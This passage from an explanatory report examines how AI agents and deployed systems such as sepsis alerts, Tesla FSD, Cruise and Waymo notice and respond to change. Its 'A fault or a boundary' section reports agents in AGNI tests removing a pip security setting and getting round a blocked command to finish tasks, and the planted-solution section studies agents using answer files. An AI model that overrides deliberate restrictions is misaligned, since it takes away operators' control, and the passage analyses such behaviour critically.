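| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 |

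Across all eight models, accuracy correlates equally with recognising the change and with the number of probes, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 for each. Wang and colleagues conclude that recognition distinguishes good agents more clearly than the amount of probing does, which is true of the top three models, where accuracy rises with recognition but falls with the number of probes. Recognition also depends partly on learning the first rule, because an agent that never understood the rule can't describe how it changed.

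A version of the test that forced agents to probe before every batch gives better evidence that probing more is not enough. The average number of different probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by about two points. This version seems to have left out the two strongest models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Sol, since the starting average matches that of the other six. Agents that choose to probe more probably also choose more informative cases, although the researchers did not measure probe quality directly.

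The task is harder because the rule changes and because the agent can't see the cases it has already decided. Average accuracy was 6.2 points higher in a version where the rule never changed, and 9.4 points higher in one where the agent could still see its past cases. But Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it could see those cases. It probed much less, and after the rule changed, some of the information it relied on was out of date.

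The six models that had clearly learned something lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level. In 36.3% of the eligible tests, agents gave the same description of the rule before and after it changed. They noticed a replacement measurement more often than a reversed one. In 17.7% of tests they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%.

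An agent can detect such a change directly by repeating an old probe. The rule is deterministic, so a different result for the same case proves that the rule has changed. The same result doesn't prove that the rule is unchanged, because a new rule may treat that case the same way. Most of the stronger models were better at recognizing changes in tests where they repeated more probes. But GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old probe per test on average. Like the agents that kept avoiding safe lava, it rarely checked beliefs it had already formed.

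### Ignoring a planted solution

Some changes help an agent instead of obstructing it. In NovelGym's pogo-stick task, both agents missed a chest that held every ingredient. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to language-model agents' tasks to test whether the agents take such opportunities.

In Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage everyday apps such as email and calendars, it was an extra command, described in the help text as returning the complete solution. The researchers recorded how often each agent saw the file or command, and how often the agent then opened, ran or otherwise referred to it. The ranges in the table cover three models.

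| Benchmark | Runs that saw the solution | Runs that used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of "environmental curiosity", by which they mean recognising and investigating observations that are unexpected but relevant. But an agent might also leave the file alone because using a planted answer looks like cheating. Developers have good reason to discourage cheating, and Singh and colleagues reject any changed task if an agent tries to cheat during a run.

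The researchers had another language model classify the runs in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it. That model found no case in which the agent suspected a trap, and the agent stated a preference for its own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. The agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution in 97% to 99% of such runs on SWE-Bench and 50% to 76% on Terminal-Bench.

This doesn't rule out a norm against cheating, because the judge had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 45% of gpt-oss-120b's unused solutions were in runs that the judge classified as mentioning the solution but making no plan to look at it. That category could include such agents. A model could also have learned to avoid answer keys without giving a reason each time.

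Other results favour the researchers' explanation. When they named the file README.md, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, about as often as when it was named solution.sh (37.1%). An agent that avoided the solution because using it might be cheating would have no obvious reason to avoid a README. Giving agents a file-editing tool made them less likely to open the solution on SWE-Bench, although the tool did not make the solution less legitimate. More reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, and a message asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant, sent when it discovered the solution, raised it to 53%.

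When instructed to run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs. The instruction both drew the model's attention to the file and gave it permission to run it, so the result fits both explanations. Inattention probably explains much of the gap, but the experiment can't measure how much. A better test would plant help that is clearly acceptable to use, such as a colleague's note giving the new location of a missing file.

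The researchers also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents use the planted solutions they found, including removing files partway through a task and restoring them later. None increased use of the solutions. Agents trained only on AppWorld used them less often than agents trained on a wider range of terminal tasks, even in AppWorld (3.7% versus 6.3%).

### A fault or a boundary

An agent that notices a change also has to decide whether it is allowed to undo the change. In the /workspace example, Singh and colleagues count restoring write access as a successful adaptation. That is right if a faulty script locked the directory, but an administrator may have locked it to preserve evidence or to protect files another team is using. Linux can also make a file system read-only after a disk error, to prevent further damage. The agent would see much the same error in all these cases.

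Several of AGNI's changes look like restrictions that a real organisation might impose. In one task, the agent has to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages, after a system-wide setting stops it from searching the public package index. In a successful run, the agent found and removed the setting, which on a company server might be a defence against malicious packages. In another task, a command for starting a server in the background returns "Operation not permitted", and in a successful run the agent started the server without that command. AGNI gives GPT-5.5 a definition of novelty that includes permission barriers as an example of what the agent is expected to correct.

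These runs are acceptable within the test, where every obstacle is artificial and the instructions imply that the agent should finish the task. But the success rate doesn't measure whether an agent would respect an intentional restriction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating operational constraints, and they suggest future tests of whether agents respect access limits. The reward for their trained models depends mainly on finishing the task, so this kind of training could teach a model to treat every barrier as a fault, though they did not test for that.

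When an agent encounters a new restriction, it can look for evidence of whether the restriction is a fault or deliberate. It can check who changed the setting and when, whether a comment or policy explains it, and whether the same restriction applies elsewhere. A lock that appeared at the moment a script crashed is probably a fault, while one that an administrator applied to every server is probably deliberate. Being able to remove a restriction is not evidence that the agent has permission to do so, since many agents run with broad privileges because that was the easiest way to set them up.

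The evidence will sometimes not show whether a restriction was intended, and overriding an intended one can do much more harm than asking unnecessarily. If asking a person delays the task by an hour, for example, and overriding an intended restriction would take 100 hours to put right, overriding is worthwhile only if the probability that the restriction was intended is below 1%. An agent could often avoid the choice by finding a harmless alternative, such as writing to a directory it already has permission to use, and reporting what it did.

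AGNI's tests give no credit for stopping to ask, because nobody is there to answer and an unfinished task counts as a failure. A fairer test would present the same error in two versions of a task. In one, the logs would show that a failed update had locked the directory, and the agent should unlock it. In the other, the directory would have a notice that it was locked for an audit, and the agent should leave it locked and report that it could not finish.

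## Failures in deployment when detection is late or the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose an administrator locks a directory for an audit and an agent unlocks it. The agent has noticed a real change but misdiagnosed it. Misdiagnosis is one of four errors that a deployed system, or the team running it, can make when the world changes.

| Error | Example | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missed detection | A hospital keeps using a model after its patients have changed | Errors build up, often before anyone can count them |
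| False alarm | A monitor triggers the withdrawal of a model that works | Users lose a good model, and staff start to ignore alarms |
| Wrong diagnosis | A car's software treats a frontal collision as a side collision | The response suits a different cause and can add to the damage |
| Repair that hides the change | A team raises an alert threshold until the number of alerts looks normal | The monitor stops raising alarms while the problem continues |

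False alarms do the least harm individually, but they can outnumber real ones. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and a harmful shift occurs twice a year. Even if the monitor detects both shifts, it will also raise between three and four false alarms a year on average, so only about a third of its alarms will be real. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm.

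### What late labels cost

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions a day and its error rate jumps from 5% to 15%, adding 100 errors a day. If the correct answer to each decision arrives 30 days later, the model makes about 3,000 extra errors before the first label from after the change arrives. CUSUM then needs about 100 labelled cases to detect a change of this size, which takes a tenth of a day and adds about ten errors.

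A faster statistical test would therefore prevent almost none of the 3,000 errors, and the team can use a much stricter test instead. Allowing an average of one false alarm per million cases, rather than one per 1,000 (one a day), would add only about ten errors.

Faster labels would help far more. If experts could check 20 randomly chosen decisions each day, CUSUM would have its 100 labels after five days, during which the system would make about 500 extra errors. The obstacle is the experts' time. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes performance monitoring as hard in practice because someone has to label data periodically. Experts also can't label an outcome before it happens.

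After a repair, the team must again wait for new labels before it can tell whether the repair worked. If the team misdiagnosed the cause and the repair does nothing, another 3,000 extra errors will occur during that wait.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

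| Week starting, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had stayed between 9% and 10% for two months, but had already reached 15% in the week starting on day 14. Counting alerts might have prompted a review about a week earlier. The pooled figures may overstate how well this would work, though, since the share varied much more among the smaller hospitals.

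A count of alerts would not have identified the cause. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to have sepsis. If none of these missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The cancellations do not explain the other 410 alerts a day. The new patients may have been sicker, or the model may have scored COVID-19 patients too high.

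Wong and colleagues, citing a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, suggest that dataset shift could have caused the increase, but they did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis in 28.2% of hospitalisations with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. A later review, *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, seems to describe the same episode. It says that a sepsis system had to be deactivated because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics, but the alert counts are not enough to establish that cause.

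Each possible cause would need a different fix. If the model overestimated the risk, its developers should recalibrate it. If the alerts were correct but too numerous for the nurses to act on, the hospital needed more staff or a stricter threshold. The alerts could also have identified sepsis correctly but set off the wrong procedure, because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. The hospital would then have to change the procedure. Pausing the alerts was a reasonable stopgap in all three cases, but it also withheld any correct alerts.

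### Camera warnings that come too late

In a vehicle, detecting a problem even a few seconds late can contribute to a crash. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD), which drives the car under a human driver's supervision. Glare or airborne particles can impair the cameras FSD relies on. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the impairment or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. A driver who needs two seconds to react at 60 miles per hour travels about 54 metres before braking, so such a late warning gives the driver little chance to avoid the crash.

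The investigation covered four crashes when it began in 2024 and nine by March 2026 (Transport Topics, 2026). Tesla cited "data and labeling limitations" when it looked for similar incidents, so others may be uncounted. The company has since updated its detection of poor visibility, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. These are an investigator's concerns, not final findings, and NHTSA was still requesting data from Tesla in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

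### Cruise: the wrong type of collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The car had detected the collision immediately but misclassified it. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence of events in a technical review published by Cruise (2024).

1. A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi began to brake just before impact and hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour.
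2. To work out where the impact had occurred, the collision software used the last position recorded by its object tracker. The pedestrian was low on the ground, and the laser sensors had a view only of a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The recorded position was wrong, and the software classified the impact as a side collision.
3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The side collision triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic.
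4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.
5. After less than a tenth of a second at rest, the taxi moved off again. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the same explanation, that the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and tried to pull the car over. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, and the published version of its report is heavily redacted, as Stanford CIS (2024) noted. But Cruise had little to gain from inventing this fault in its own software.

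Exponent found no broken sensor, and the software worked as its designers intended. But the design assumed that the tracker would have the object's correct location just before impact, and it didn't. Only this location error changed the response to the collision. The tracker had also stopped consistently classifying the object as a pedestrian, but the software treats everything that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian when it chooses a collision response. A diagnosis can be vague about many things as long as it is right about the detail that determines which repair is needed.

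A separate check on the car's own condition finally stopped it. The trapped pedestrian was resisting the car's motion, which made one wheel turn differently from the others and put the car into a "degraded state" that required it to stop. The check detected an anomaly without identifying the cause, and stopping happened to be the right response. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

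Cruise's response was slower. Koopman notes that the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while the crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The company spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to estimate how often the error could recur, and did not pause its whole driverless fleet until 26 October.

### Waymo: thousands of requests for the same answer

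A system can diagnose a problem correctly and still cause harm if it is too cautious about acting on the diagnosis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can recognise a dark traffic light and are designed to treat the junction as a four-way stop. They sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and they worked in smaller outages.

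This time the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that there were few problems early in the blackout, but that requests increased as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Cars waited in the road for an answer, and some stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). City officials counted more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Hoodline (2025) put Waymo's fleet in the city at 800 to 1,000, so the officials probably counted stalls of two minutes or more, including repeated stalls by the same car.

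The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Under a state law, companies had until July 2026 to start connecting emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

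A small example shows why the checks failed so abruptly. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If requests arrive at five a minute, nobody waits long. If a blackout raises the rate to twelve, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits about 12 minutes for an answer. Staffing that is ample for unrelated requests can be inadequate when one cause affects the whole fleet.

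Waymo's fix was to diagnose an outage once for the whole fleet. Jain told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026) that the company can now tell its cars when a region has lost power, so they no longer need to contact remote staff at each dark traffic light. This relies more on the cars' own decisions. To support the change, Waymo says its cars crossed 7,000 dark junctions without incident on the day of the outage. If those crossings were independent and comparable, the record would still be compatible with an incident rate of up to about 1 in 2,300. It is also weaker evidence about crossings without a remote check, because remote workers had approved some of the 7,000.

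The repair is also specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In his letter to the state, the mayor blamed trouble with crowds and heavy traffic, which information about power cuts would not have solved.

### When a successful model looks wrong

In all these cases the change came from outside the system, but a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients, and 40% of them will die without early treatment. A model correctly predicts this risk and alerts staff when a patient's risk exceeds 30%. Staff treat the patients early, which halves the death rate to 20%. The records now contain 200 deaths where the model predicted 400, so the model seems to have become badly inaccurate.

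A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would raise an alarm, and the evidence would look like concept shift. The usual repair for concept shift is to retrain on recent labels. The table shows what happens if the hospital does this.

| Model in use | Predicted risk | Alerts and early treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No | 400 |
| Original model | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Retrained on treated patients | 20% | No | 400 |
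| Retrained again | 40% | Yes | 200 |

The first retraining causes 200 additional deaths, even though the new model accurately describes its training data. The example exaggerates the effect of the alerts, but its premise is realistic. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. With that reduction, 324 of the patients would die, and the model would seem to overestimate their risk by about eight percentage points. Such studies can't fully separate the effect of the alerts from other improvements in care, and Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably.

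To correct for the feedback, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without an alert. It can include early treatment in the training data, but this works only if some similar patients did not receive it, and there are none if staff treat everyone the model flags. The hospital could create a comparison group by withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients. With 20 high-risk patients in the group, about four more would die than with alerts, and the estimated risk would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. It would be better to randomise patients close to the alert threshold, where doctors are unsure whether early treatment helps, although the results may not apply to patients at higher risk.

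### When a repair silences the monitor

Retraining on treated patients would also pass the monitor's checks at first, because the new predictions match the old outcomes. Other repairs can hide a problem for longer. Suppose the hospitals in the sepsis study had responded to the extra alerts by raising the threshold until only 9% of patients triggered one, as before the pandemic. With 6,634 patients, that would have meant about 600 alerts a day instead of 1,363. A monitor that counted alerts would have shown a normal number, but the patients would have been just as different from those before the pandemic, and the hospitals would have missed more than 700 alerts a day, some of them possibly correct.

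The same thing can happen unintentionally. One adaptive forecasting filter learned to correct for a lasting change, and its errors then stopped revealing that change. Waymo's repair has a related side effect. A surge in confirmation requests is a sign of trouble, and that sign is lost when cars stop sending requests at dark traffic lights.

A team can avoid this by monitoring something the repair doesn't alter, such as the inputs, the death rate or the errors of a frozen copy of the old model. The frozen copy takes extra computing and still needs labels to measure its errors. Its errors will also keep triggering alarms about a change the team has already dealt with, so somebody has to decide when to replace the copy.

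### A safe fallback while the cause is unknown

When a monitor raises an alarm, a system can switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour meant to be safe whatever the cause. A hospital can turn off its alerts and rely on doctors and nurses. Car makers call the equivalent a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a suitable place. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, since the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The Cruise and Waymo cases show that the best fallback depends on the cause of the problem, which the car may not have identified.

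| Situation | Stay where it is | Move on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian trapped under the car | Avoids further injury | Drags the pedestrian |
| Minor side collision | Blocks a lane | Clears the road |
| Dark traffic lights across a city | Many cars block junctions and emergency vehicles | Usually works, if the car treats the junction as a four-way stop |

When the car can't tell a trapped pedestrian from a minor side collision, staying put is clearly better, because a blocked lane does much less harm than a severe injury. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so the wait would have lasted about three seconds after the car first stopped, plus the time to look at the video. During a citywide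 blackout, the wait could be much longer.

A fallback can also come in degrees. Cruise's cars had five degraded states. In the mildest, a car could finish its shift before going in for maintenance. In the next, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to base. The other three ranged from pulling over at the roadside to stopping quickly in the lane. The choice of state depended on how much driving ability remained, so the car could select one without diagnosing the cause of the impairment. This works for failing equipment, but it would not have identified the danger after the collision, when the car could still drive normally.

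### Human review

People can diagnose causes that the software's designers did not foresee, but their time is limited. Reviewing 1,000 decisions a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which requires more than six full-time workers. KQED reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country in March 2026. That is enough only if few vehicles need help at once.

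Human reviewers can also be wrong and override a system's correct response. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

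That incident came after Waymo had recalled its vehicles for a software repair in December, when Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). A software repair would have prevented the January pass only if it also stopped a remote worker's wrong answer from overriding the car.

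### Trials and rollback

A team that is unsure of its diagnosis can try the repair on a small share of cases first. In the earlier example, the model makes 1,000 decisions a day, 100 extra errors occur each day, and labels take 30 days to arrive. The team could apply a repair to 5% of decisions for 35 days, which is long enough for the first labels to arrive and for a few days of comparison. If the repair raises the error rate by another ten percentage points, the trial causes about 175 additional errors, whereas applying it everywhere would have caused about 3,500. But if the repair works, limiting it to 5% of decisions allows about 3,300 errors that an immediate full release would have prevented. A small trial therefore makes most sense when the diagnosis is doubtful or a bad repair could do serious harm.

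Trials often miss rare failures. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a trial of one million miles would have less than a 10% chance of including such a collision, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million miles. Cruise instead relied on simulation and past data, and installed its repair in a human-supervised test fleet before any return to driverless service. The company states in the recall filing that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. This tests the repair against a known failure and gives less assurance about unforeseen collisions.

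A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at scale. If 5% of Waymo's taxis had used confirmation checks during the blackout, the remote staff could probably have answered every request, and the checks would have looked like a sensible precaution.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, is quick and needs no diagnosis beyond a suspicion that an update caused the problem. The team has to keep the old version and any data formats it depends on working, and restoring it also removes whatever the update had improved. If the world has changed, the old version may be no better. For example, no earlier release of a sepsis model had been trained on COVID-19 patients. The old version may also contain the same fault. Cruise's driverless releases had included the faulty collision software since October 2021, so going back even a year's worth of versions would not have removed it.
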